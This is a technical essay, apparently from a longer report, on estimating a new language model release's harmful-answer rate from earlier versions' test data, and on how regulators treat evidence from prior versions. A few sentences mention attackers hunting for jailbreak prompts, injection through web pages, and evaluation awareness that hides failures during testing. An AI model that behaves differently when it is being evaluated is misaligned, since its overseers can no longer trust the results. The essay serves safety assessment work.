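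The warning matters less for a short test. Suppose the assessor treats the fitted Beta(6.6, 229.6) as the distribution for the old version's failure rate and is 90% confident that the sixth release is no worse. After 50 prompts with no failures, the worst-case expected failure rate is about 2.7%, compared with 2.3% from the ordinary calculation. The gap becomes serious when the assessor wants to claim a rate far below what the old version demonstrated.

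### A vehicle in a new city

A regulator usually wants a high probability that the failure rate is below a limit, rather than an expected rate. Salako and colleagues find the worst case for this kind of claim. In one example, a company that has tested an autonomous vehicle in City A wants to use it in City B, with 95% confidence that it causes at most one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the US average for human drivers.

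Without data from City A, suppose the company is 90% confident that it has met a much stricter design goal of one fatal accident per 10 billion miles. The worst prior puts that 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. After n miles without a fatal accident, the confidence is

0.9 × (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% after 75.5 million miles. By the rule of three, a company without any prior belief would need about 300 million.

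Now suppose that the company is 90% confident of meeting the goal in each city, and 95% confident that the vehicle is no more dangerous in City B than in City A. The worst prior divides the probability among four cases:

- 85%: the vehicle exactly meets the goal in both cities.
- 5%: it is nearly perfect in City A but just worse than human drivers in City B.
- 5%: it is just worse than human drivers in both.
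- 5%: it has a fatal accident on every mile in City A but meets the goal in City B.

The formula that Salako and colleagues derive from this prior gives the following requirements:

| Miles in City A without a fatal accident | Miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| None | 75.5 million |
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 1.02 billion |

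The first mile in City A raises the requirement because it rules out the fourth case, in which the vehicle was safe in City B. After that, more evidence from City A helps for a while by making the third case less likely.

Beyond about 460 million miles, more of the old evidence starts to weaken the case that the vehicle is safe in City B. A vehicle that exactly meets the goal has only a 37% chance of completing 10 billion miles without a fatal accident, while a nearly perfect one almost certainly will. A clean record of that length therefore makes it more likely that the vehicle is nearly perfect in the first city. In the worst case, such a vehicle is unsafe in City B, and nothing the company has said rules this out.

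With 99% confidence in improvement, 460 million miles in City A would be enough without any driving in City B. But if that confidence is below the 90% confidence in the design goal, its exact value does not affect the requirement.

The same reasoning can reduce the number of tests the sixth release needs. Suppose the old rate is known to be 2.8%, c is 90%, and the assessor wants to be 95% confident that the new rate is below 6%. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability at 2.8% and 10% just above 6%, so 23 prompts without a failure are enough. With a flat prior and no old data, the assessor would need 48.

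This mathematics applies to a new version in an old setting and to an old version in a new setting, but the belief in improvement can be wrong in either case. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4 in flight conditions that proved more demanding. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative inference to vehicles whose conditions change from autumn and winter to spring and summer, and weights the evidence collected after the change separately. If a language model is given a web browser, the assessor would need a separate argument before claiming a high c, even though the change of setting might look small.

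### When the new version fails a test

The calculations so far assume that the new version passes every test. A single failure can change the result drastically. In the example with 23 prompts, the assessor said only that the new rate was probably at most 2.8%, so it could be exactly zero. After one failure, the worst prior is therefore one that puts the 90% probability at a rate of zero, which the failure rules out. The remaining 10% is at rates of 6% or more, so the confidence that the rate is below 6% drops to zero.

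The assessor can avoid this if they are also certain that no version of this model has a failure rate below 0.5%. The confidence after one failure in 50 prompts is then 92%, which still narrowly misses the 95% standard but reflects the other 49 answers.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this problem for any number of failures. In their example, an assessor wants a 99% probability that a program will handle its next 46 requests correctly. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 tests without a failure. They then keep only that prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior that agrees with those three probabilities requires 46,861 tests.

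| Failures observed | Total tests needed, uniform prior | Total tests needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The tenfold difference when no failures are observed comes from the shape of the uniform prior, which puts most of its probability on very high failure rates that a few tests can rule out. The worst prior concentrates the same probability at a rate that is too high for the claim but hard to rule out. An assessor who uses a uniform prior because it seems neutral is therefore making a strong assumption about how often bad versions fail.

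If the middle range extended to 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, no amount of further testing could support the claim after a single failure. The worst prior could put all the probability for that range at its upper end, where the chance of 46 correct answers in a row is below the required 99%. The assessor would then have to justify a more detailed prior or make a weaker claim.

### Ranges of priors for language models

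Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply a related idea to language models in a method called HIP-LLM. Like HiBayES, it groups test questions into subdomains and domains. Subdomains in the same domain share a beta prior with an uncertain mean and weight. The assessor gives a range for each of the numbers that describe this uncertainty, and the method calculates the result for many combinations of values from these ranges. It reports the full range of results, not only the worst.

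The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. The clearest result is that expected accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on the other. If the share of questions from the harder benchmark rises from 10% to 90%, its expected accuracy falls from 87% to 59%. For Sonnet 4.5, the same change lowers expected accuracy only from 89% to 85%. The comparison between models is less reliable, because GPT-4o ranks last on the harder benchmark in the paper's table but ahead of two other models in its graph.

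The evidence that HIP-LLM improves accuracy is weak. The paper compares it with HiBayES and two simpler methods on simulated data with a known success rate of 58.6%. With 100 to 1,000 questions per subdomain and the correct mix of tasks, the simpler methods were off by 0.6 and 0.8 points, HiBayES by 1.1, and HIP-LLM's range of estimates by 0.4 to 1.2. With ten times as many questions, two of the three reported ranges for HIP-LLM's median lie entirely below its reported 90% interval, which is impossible. HIP-LLM does still show how much its estimates depend on the prior.

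HIP-LLM analyses each model separately rather than pooling versions, but an assessor could use earlier versions to choose the range of priors. For the sixth release, suppose the assessor accepts any beta prior with a mean from 1.5% to 5% and a weight from 43 to 1,050 prompts. After no failures in 50 prompts, the estimated failure rate is between 0.7% and 4.8%. After ten failures in 50, it is between 2.3% and 13.1%. The upper end is still well below the observed 20% because the range includes only priors that treat the sixth release as fairly similar to the others.

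### When test results depend on each other

All these calculations assume that test results are independent given the failure rate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt this assumption. Their model adds the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If that probability is higher than the overall failure rate, both failures and successes tend to cluster.

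Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the sixth release's failure rate is at most 1% and wants to know whether it is below 6%. The assessor also thinks there is a 5% chance that the results are positively dependent. The worst prior uses that 5% for a version that has a failure rate just above 6% but keeps giving the same result throughout a test. Such a version has a 94% chance of passing a test of any length. As the clean prompts accumulate, the confidence that the rate is below 6% first rises and then falls:

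| Prompts without a failure | Worst-case confidence that the rate is below 6% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 30 | 92% |
| 200 | 72% |
| 500 | 11% |

The drop has a sensible explanation. Even a good version with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 500 prompts, and a completely clean record is more likely if something prevents the test from revealing failures. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be too easy or that failures may go unnoticed. For language models, the faulty grader and evaluation awareness discussed earlier could have the same effect. An assessor who sees such a clean record should therefore check the test before running more of it.

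Assuming independence is less harmful when there are few tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares this assumption with the worst case for three priors. At first, both give almost the same confidence. After many tests, assuming independence can give the most optimistic confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate.

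Starting every task in a new chat makes independence more plausible, and HIP-LLM assumes that evaluators do this. To examine what happens when a model remembers earlier questions, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also asked roughly 300 questions in one long conversation. They then repeated the analysis with success rates of 94% and 94.5% on that benchmark instead of 91.5%, and the results shifted smoothly. But changing the success rate doesn't account for dependence between answers, which would also make the intervals too narrow. The researchers say their method should not be used for agents, whose tasks can depend on one another through memory and tools.

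### Attackers who search for failures

Conservative inference uses the worst-case prior, but it still assumes that the test prompts match those the version will receive in use. An attacker breaks this assumption by searching for prompts that make the model fail. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat security as a separate property from reliability because security depends on an adversary's goals and capabilities.

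Suppose a version fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts. An attacker who tries 1,000 independent prompts from that distribution has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and a skilled attacker would need fewer attempts. The attacker can then reuse the prompt or publish it. If one request in 1,000 uses a published attack that works 90% of the time, the version's overall failure rate almost doubles, from 0.1% to 0.19%. Even a very large test of ordinary prompts would not have predicted this increase.

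Reweighting by request type, as described earlier, helps only if the assessor knows which attacks people will use, how often they will use them, and how well those attacks work. The attack that matters most may not exist at the time of the test. Attackers also adapt to the safeguards the developer adds, so results from one month may not hold in the next.

Attacks also make failures cluster, because an attacker who finds a weakness keeps using it. In Salako and Zhao's vehicle example, consecutive failures require more subsequent testing than the same number of isolated ones. But their model assumes dependence only between neighbouring trials, so it does not describe an attacker who saves a successful prompt and reuses it weeks later.

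Confidence that a new version has improved also has to be specific to the type of attack. A new release may refuse more ordinary harmful requests than its predecessor but be easier to manipulate through a web page it reads. An assessor could define each trial as a whole attack by a tester with a fixed amount of time, and estimate how often such attacks succeed. The estimate applies to attackers with similar skills and resources, but it doesn't put an upper bound on how often a better attacker could succeed.

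### Whether the worst case is too cautious

Worst-case bounds can give results that seem unreasonable. One failure can outweigh any number of successes, and a longer clean record can reduce confidence. The priors that produce the worst case often describe odd beliefs, such as that a vehicle is nearly perfect in one city and just below standard in another. Hardly anyone would choose such a prior, so a developer might reasonably ask why a release's approval should depend on it.

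Supporters reply that the method shows what the assessor's stated beliefs leave open. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to the odd vehicle, but point out that none of the stated beliefs rules it out. An assessor with evidence against it can add that as a further belief. For example, they might be able to argue that the chance of improvement doesn't depend on how safe the vehicle was in City A. In the researchers' comparison, an assessor with a partial version of this belief needed the fewest new tests once the old record was very large, although even then the number needed eventually rose. Salako and Muhammad show that the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the assessor specifies the prior in more and more detail.

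This reply is logically convincing, but in practice each added belief needs evidence, and an assessor who keeps adding beliefs until the result looks reasonable has in effect chosen a prior. Salako and colleagues call choosing beliefs because they give favourable results "an unethical and dangerous practice".

Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior depends on the claim and the test results, so an assessor cannot use one safe prior for every claim and every set of results. For example, an assessor who has bounded the expected failure rate still needs a separate calculation of the probability that the rate is below 6%.

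Littlewood and colleagues accept that their bounds are sometimes too conservative to use directly in a safety case. They suggest using them to check more optimistic models, by calculating how confident an assessor would have to be in the improvement to reach the same conclusion. Suppose the old failure rate is 2.8% and the sixth release has no failures in 50 prompts. To be 95% confident that the new rate is below 6%, the assessor must have been at least 78% confident before the test that the release was no worse than its predecessors. The fitted beta prior gave 95% confidence that the rate was below 6% before any tests of the new release. An assessor whose only evidence is that three of the last four changes were improvements could justify about 75% confidence, slightly less than the 78% required.

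## Checking the pooled estimate and choosing how many new tests to run

The fitted prior and the worst-case bounds both depend on beliefs about how much one release differs from the next. An assessor can test these beliefs by taking releases that already have results and treating each in turn as if it were new, a method forecasters call back-testing.

### Back-testing on past releases

To back-test the beta prior, the assessor fits it to the releases before a given one and calculates the range that should contain 95% of possible results for that release. The range has to allow for sampling noise as well as the between-version spread. The assessor records whether the actual result fell inside, adds the release to the history and repeats the process. Estimating a spread takes at least two releases, so the five in the running example allow three predictions:

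| Release predicted | Fitted to releases | Estimated spread | 95% range, failures in 400 | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–2 | 0 | 4–17 | 20 |
| 4 | 1–3 | 1.2 points | 4–27 | 10 |
| 5 | 1–4 | 1.0 points | 4–24 | 6 |

The back-test's miss on release 3 shows that the model was far too confident. The first two releases had such similar results that the estimated spread was zero, and with that estimate the probability of 20 or more failures was only 0.3%.

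The two successes are weak evidence that the ranges are reliable. Ranges that contained the result only half the time would still succeed twice in a row 25% of the time. Even three successes out of three would be compatible with ranges that contain the result only 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the ranges contain at least 90% of results, an assessor would need 29 successful predictions in a row, which would take 31 releases. A single miss would not prove the ranges unreliable, since even perfectly calibrated 95% ranges miss at least once in three predictions 14% of the time. How far the result fell outside the range matters more than the number of misses.

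Testing each harm category separately would give more predictions, but a release may get worse in several categories at once, so the predictions would not be independent.

A back-test should also include a simple method for comparison, such as predicting that each release will have the same rate as the one before it. In the running example, this method has a typical error of 2.3 points, compared with 1.8 points for predicting each rate from the average of all earlier releases. This slightly favours pooling, though the comparison again covers only three cases.

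Recent data can still predict better when the prompts change over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) kept the model fixed and grouped its scores by the year of the test data. The latest year's score was the best single predictor of the next year's, and the prediction error grew steadily with the age of the data. Two GPT-5.6 models did worse on later years of one dataset and better on later years of another. Pooled results from old prompts can therefore become poor predictors of results in current use even if the weights never change, so a back-test should record when the prompts were written as well as when each version was released.

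Simulations can include many more releases than a real history does. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) gave eight simulated models success rates on 30 questions, then changed the rates at random to mimic an update, repeating this 50,000 times. Using the old versions' results as a prior made rankings of the updated models more accurate when each had only a few trials. But the heaviest prior, worth 16 trials per question, made the rankings less accurate once more new results were available. The simulated updates were small and equally likely to help or harm, so the study provides little evidence about a release that suddenly becomes dangerous.

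### Predictive checks and leaving versions out

A predictive check compares the real results with results simulated from the fitted model. In the running example, release 3 stands out most, with 20 failures. If we simulate sets of five releases from the fitted beta prior, about a third of the sets include a release with 20 or more failures, so the check reveals no problem. However, the check is weak because we used release 3 in fitting the prior.

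Refitting the prior with each release left out avoids this problem and shows how much the conclusions depend on any one release:

| Release left out | Estimated spread | Sixth release's pooled rate after 10 failures in 50 | Probability that its rate is below 5%, before testing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 points | 5.8% | 96% |
| 1 | 1.3 points | 7.0% | 94% |
| 2 | 1.2 points | 6.4% | 94% |
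| 3 | 0 | 2.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.3 points | 6.9% | 93% |
| 5 | 1.0 points | 5.5% | 96% |

Without release 3, the estimated spread between releases is zero, and the pooled estimate from the other four gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a result as bad as release 3's. Nearly all the evidence that releases differ comes from this one release, so the assessor should find out what was unusual about it. If the cause was a stricter grader, regrading the responses would solve the problem. If the developer produced a worse model, release 3 has to stay in, because it is the only evidence in the data that this can happen. Dropping it as an outlier would produce a prior that assigns no probability to the next release being unsafe.

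### What a 95% interval covers

A 95% empirical Bayes interval should contain the true rate for 95% of releases drawn from the fitted population. It can achieve this average and still nearly always miss the true rate of an unusual release. Suppose the sixth release has a true failure rate of 8%. Under the fitted beta prior, its 95% interval reaches 8% only if at least 9 of its 50 answers are harmful. This has a 1.7% probability, so the interval would miss the true rate more than 98% of the time.

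Even average coverage can fall short if the prior has the wrong shape. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that 95% intervals that assume normally distributed true values contain the true value only 74% of the time for some other distributions. The potential shortfall grows with the amount of shrinkage. As a rule of thumb, it is less than 5 percentage points if an estimate gives at least 30% of its weight to the unit's own data.

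The five earlier releases easily meet this condition, with weights of 63%, but the sixth does not, with a weight of only 17%. At that weight, worst-case coverage is about 88%, even if the assessor knows the spread exactly. Raising the weight to 30% would take about 100 prompts.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a robust interval that keeps the pooled estimate but uses a larger margin. Shrinkage biases each estimate towards the group's value. The bias for a particular release is unknown, but the between-version spread determines its average square. They therefore widen the interval until it gives at least 95% coverage for every distribution of true rates with that spread.

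For the sixth release, a normal approximation gives these margins on either side of the estimate:

| Interval | Margin | Upper end after 0 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary empirical Bayes | 1.9 points | 4.2% |
| Robust empirical Bayes | 3.2 points | 5.5% |

The recommended version of the robust interval is narrower because it also uses an estimate of how heavy the distribution's tails are, but five releases are too few to estimate that usefully.

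The robust guarantee still applies to average coverage over many units. Armstrong and colleagues tested it on simulated groups of 100 to 500. In groups of 100 with normal noise, the lowest average coverage was about 92%, compared with 79% for the ordinary intervals. They offer no guarantee for small groups, where the estimated spread may be badly wrong. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) used the same kind of interval for subgroups of a randomised trial. Average coverage stayed above 95%, and the intervals were 15–50% shorter than those from the trial data alone, but the paper warns that coverage can be too low for certain subgroups.

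An assessor who insists on 95% coverage for each release separately gains little from pooling. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1961 result by Pratt implying that intervals with this guarantee can be at most 15% shorter on average than ordinary ones. Pooling can shorten intervals by much more if the assessor accepts worse coverage for unusual releases.

### How many prompts the claim needs

Suppose the developer wants to claim that the sixth release's failure rate is below 5% with 95% probability. With a uniform prior and n prompts without a failure, the probability is

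1 − 0.95^(n + 1),

which first reaches 95% at n = 58. With the half-and-half robust mixture, 18 prompts without a failure are enough. The fitted beta prior gives about 96% before any test of the new release.

| Prior | Clean prompts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 58 | 31% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Robust mixture, half and half | 18 | 70% | 40% | 15% |
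| Fitted beta | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A release decision should not rest on the 96%, because this figure describes the population that the earlier releases seem to come from. It would be the same for any sixth release, including one whose refusal training had failed. It is also sensitive to the estimation method and to which releases are included. Estimating the spread by marginal likelihood raises it to 99%, while using the James–Stein weight lowers it to 89%. Leaving out any one of releases 1, 2 and 4 also brings it below 95%.

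The weakness of the 58-prompt test is that it rejects most good releases, because a version with a 2% failure rate has only a 31% chance of 58 clean answers. A larger test can allow some failures and still support the same claim under the uniform prior:

| Failures allowed | Prompts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 31% |
| 1 | 92 | 45% |
| 4 | 180 | 71% |
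| 9 | 310 | 90% |

In each case, a version with a true rate of 5% has only about a 5% chance of passing.

Old data are more useful for choosing between these tests than for replacing them. Under the fitted prior, the sixth release has a 23% chance of passing the 58-prompt test and a 62% chance of passing the 310-prompt test. If these estimates are wrong, the developer may have chosen an inefficient test, but a dangerous release is no more likely to pass.

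### The costs of wrong decisions

The 95% standard implies a judgement about costs. Let H be the cost of approving a version whose failure rate is too high, and D the cost of holding back an acceptable one. Approval has the lower expected cost if

probability that the version is acceptable > H / (H + D).

A threshold of 95% is therefore right when a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 99% is right when it is 99 times as bad. Using the same threshold for rude answers and help with weapons would make sense only if a missed harm were worse than a false alarm by a similar factor in both cases.

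Expected loss also affects how many tests to run. In an invented example, 90% of new releases have a failure rate of 2% and the other 10% have a rate of 10%. The table shows the expected loss under each rule, not counting the tests themselves, where one false alarm is a loss of 1.

| Rule | Expected cost if a missed harm costs 10 | Expected cost if a missed harm costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without testing | 1.00 | 5.00 |
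| 18 prompts, no failures | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| 58 prompts, no failures | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 310 prompts, up to 9 failures | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The short test is better than the 58-prompt test if a missed harm is less than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm, and worse otherwise. The 310-prompt test is better than both unless the extra grading is about a third to a half as bad as delaying a good release. That is unlikely for single-answer prompts but possible for agents, where one trial can take hours.

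A developer can also release a model with restrictions instead of fully approving it or holding it back. Anthropic uses safety evaluations to decide which safeguards to ship with a model as well as whether to deploy it. Releasing a doubtful version to fewer users or with stricter filters reduces the harm from a false alarm, which makes a stricter test easier to accept.

### Running both versions on the same prompts

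A developer that still has the old version can give both versions the same prompts. Each prompt then serves as its own control, and the comparison depends only on prompts where one version failed and the other did not. McNemar's test, the standard method for such pairs, checks whether one version failed on more of these prompts than chance would explain.

Suppose an old version fails on 14 of 400 prompts and a new one fails on 6 of the same prompts, with 4 prompts failed by both. The old version alone failed on 10 prompts, and the new one alone on 2. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.9% of the time. Treating the results as two separate samples gives about 7%, so pairing the results by prompt makes the same data more informative.

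*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that the usual formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and was close to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. These were accuracy tests, and results from closely related versions may be more strongly correlated.

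Pairing avoids the need to estimate how releases vary, but it measures only the difference between two versions. If both fail on 10% of prompts, a perfect paired test will show no difference. A paired test can still supply the confidence in improvement that conservative Bayesian inference requires. In the example, a uniform prior on the share of disagreements that go against the new version gives 99% confidence that the new version is no worse. The record of three improvements in four changes could justify only about 75% confidence.

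Paired tests still need enough prompts. If two versions each fail on 2.8% of 50 prompts, their results would differ on at most about 3, but a one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least five differences to reach significance, even if they all favor the same version. The comparison also makes the new version look safer than it is if the developer trained it on those prompts or chose the prompts because the old version had failed on them.

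### Sequential testing

An assessor could keep testing until the answer is clear instead of fixing the number of prompts in advance. This saves effort but makes an ordinary analysis misleading. Suppose the assessor checks after every prompt and approves the release as soon as the uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%. A version with a rate of exactly 5% then has about a 12% chance of being approved within 180 prompts, more than twice its chance in a single test of fixed size.

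Kher and colleagues point out that a Bayesian posterior remains valid when earlier results determine what to test next. The same is true if those results determine when to stop, provided that the prior is right. An assessor needs a different method to get a limit on false approvals that holds regardless of the prior.

One such method is an e-process, a running score that cannot be expected to grow if the claim under test is false. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate language models. To test whether the sixth release is below 5%, the assessor could start with a score of 1 and multiply it after each answer:

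- by 0.98/0.95 ≈ 1.03 after a safe answer;
- by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 after a harmful one.

The expected multiplier is 1 if the true failure rate is 5% and less than 1 if it is higher. In both cases, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often the assessor checks it. Approval takes 97 prompts with no failures, and each failure adds about 30 more. A release with a true failure rate of 2% would need about 250 prompts on average.

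The 0.02 in these multipliers is the failure rate the assessor expects from a good release, and old data can help set it. A poor choice makes the test slower but keeps the chance of a false approval within the 5% limit. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, apply this idea to individual questions. They use earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly, then build a range for its overall accuracy that stays valid whenever testing stops, even if the predictions are wrong. Drawing questions at random sometimes worked better than choosing the most informative ones.

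Their starting point was *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), which also learns from earlier models but fixes the number of questions in advance. With randomly drawn prompts, its estimate for a safety test would be

average predicted failure rate over all prompts + average of (actual − predicted) over the prompts tested.

The second term corrects the predictions, so the estimate, unlike a pooled rate, is right on average even if the new version behaves nothing like the old ones. But the estimate improves only if old results predict which prompts will fail, and predicting that may be difficult when failures are rare.

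The number of new tests needed depends heavily on the method. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general margin of error that holds at every stopping point. For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, this margin would require about 1,220 clean prompts, compared with 97 for the score above, because it does not use the small variance of rare events.

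*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a Bayesian tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the credible interval is narrow enough. In nine trials, it would have cut the planned runs by 57–97% and changed the scores by only 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method requires exchangeable results within each group and questions in random order. For success rates below 1%, it treats the interval as five times wider than it is, to avoid stopping before a rare success appears. None of the nine trials had a rate that low, but Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

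An assessor using this tool for safety should count harmful answers as the successes. If safe answers count instead, a good model scores close to 100% and the extra caution never applies. The nine trials used a target interval 5 points wide, which is too coarse to support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%, so the assessor should also set a narrower target.

### What to report

Readers need enough information to redo the analysis without the old data. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations in any safety plan. Batalis recommends asking what the researchers measured and what claims the result supports. Both questions are harder to answer for a pooled estimate, because most of the data may come from models other than the one the claim is about.

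If the sixth release had no failures in 50 prompts, a minimal report could contain the following:

| Item | Entry for the sixth release |
|---|---|
| Claim | Failure rate below 5% on the common prompt pool, in the tested deployment setting |
| Raw counts | 0 of 50; earlier releases 12, 8, 20, 10 and 6 of 400 each |
| Result without pooling | 93% probability that the claim is true, with a uniform prior |
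| Pooled estimate | 2.3%, with a 99% probability that the claim is true |
| Sources | All five earlier releases, with test dates, graders and settings; any data left out, and why |
| Weights | Old data count as 236 prompts; the release's own results have 17% of the weight |
| Sensitivity to the spread | Estimates from 1.8% to 2.5% across three fitting methods; claim at least 98% probable under each |
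| Sensitivity to relevance | In the robust mixture, the claim reaches 95% if the old data start with a weight of at least 4% |
| Checks | Two of three back-test predictions correct; estimated spread falls to zero without release 3 |
| Stopping rule | 50 prompts, fixed before the test |

The claim looks fairly secure here because the new results nearly support it by themselves. Without any of the old data, eight more clean answers would be enough. With ten clean answers instead of 50, the fitted prior would still give a probability above 95%, but the probability without pooling would be only 43%. The report would then show that the claim rested almost entirely on data from other models.

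## What standards, laws and developers accept from an earlier version

Long before language models existed, regulators had to decide what they could infer about a new system from an old one's record. Some of their rules require evidence about the new version itself, while others accept evidence that it resembles the old one.

### Proven in use

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. It lets a manufacturer support a safety claim with a record of past operation, known as "proven in use" evidence. According to Salako and colleagues, the record must come from an identical system under identical conditions, so one from a slightly different version or slightly different conditions does not count.

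The sixth release has different weights from its predecessors, so under this rule their 2,000 graded answers would not count. Its own record would also restart whenever the developer gave it a new tool or new system instructions. A service that changes its model without changing the name could never build up a record.

Salako and colleagues consider this too strict. They accept that a small change can radically reduce reliability, but say this is rare, so the old record keeps some relevance. That is reasonable for bug fixes in ordinary software but harder to defend for retraining a language model, because fine-tuning on harmless data often made models less safe. The strict rule also spares the assessor from quantifying the old record's relevance.

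### Equivalence rules

French railway law allows more use of an earlier version. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a change to a railway system must leave safety "at least equivalent" to its previous level, a requirement known as "globally at least equivalent". Engineers can argue that the changed system meets this requirement partly by analysing the design, without a long new operating record.

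If "globally" means that only the total risk counts, an improvement in one area can offset a worse result in another. Suppose a model fails on 2.8% of prompts in each of five equally common harm categories. A new version that fails on 1% in four of them and 10% in the fifth has the same overall rate, but few people would call it equivalent if the fifth category were weapons.

The strength of a design argument depends on the kind of change. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The new system can fail only where the old one would have failed, so its failure rate should not be higher. A developer could make the same argument after adding a filter that only blocks answers and doesn't change the model. If the failure rate was 2.8% without the filter, it should be at most 2.8% with it, unless blocked users respond by sending riskier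 requests.

Retraining does not support this argument, because it can create new failures while removing old ones. In the earlier paired comparison, the new version failed on fewer prompts overall but failed on two that the old version had handled safely. A better training method is also weaker evidence. Salako and colleagues point out that such evidence concerns the systems a method usually produces, and that a particular system may be unusually poor. A prior fitted to earlier releases has the same limitation.

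#### Medical devices

Under the FDA's 510(k) process, a manufacturer can sell a medical device after showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs significantly, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. The manufacturer therefore has to provide more evidence about the new device when it is less similar to the old one.

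The older device may have reached the market through equivalence to a still older one, so small losses of safety can accumulate. If each version of a model failed 10% more often than the one before, a failure rate of 2.8% would become 7.3% after ten versions. A 400-prompt test would probably miss each step. The first, for example, would raise the rate only from 2.8% to 3.1%. An assessor can guard against this by also comparing each new version with a fixed early one.

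Since the end of 2022, US law has also allowed medical device manufacturers to agree certain changes with the FDA in advance. For a device that uses AI, the manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" describing the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will test them. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. This is a better model for AI releases than equivalence alone, because each changed version has to pass tests that the manufacturer specified beforehand.

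Such a plan would need to limit repeated attempts. Suppose it required a candidate to complete 58 prompts without a failure, and a developer tested ten candidates, each with a true failure rate of 5%. At least one would pass about 41% of the time, compared with 5% for a single candidate. The developer should therefore have to report every candidate it tested, including those that failed.

### The EU's rule on similar models

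The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to meet them. Its safety chapter explicitly lets a developer borrow from an earlier model by treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer judges this separately for each systemic risk, which can include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

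A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter appeared on July 10, 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received a report on it.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
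3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

1. After looking for risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
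3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

Only the benchmark condition requires new measurements. Lower scores count as safer, which makes sense for tests of dangerous capabilities but not for tests of how often a model refuses harmful requests. The last condition covers tendencies and safeguards, but only differences the developer knows about, and a developer that tests less will know of fewer. The first condition for the reference model is also lenient, because a model released before July 2025 can qualify without going through the Code's assessment.

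#### What the status changes

A developer that meets the conditions still has to run its own evaluations and send the AI Office a report, with a written justification for using the rule. The status removes the following duties:

| Normal duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have qualified outside evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment | Not required for that risk |
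| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Not required for that risk |
| Update the report every six months, for the developer's most capable models | Not required if the status covers every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report where this is needed to manage systemic risks | Not required |

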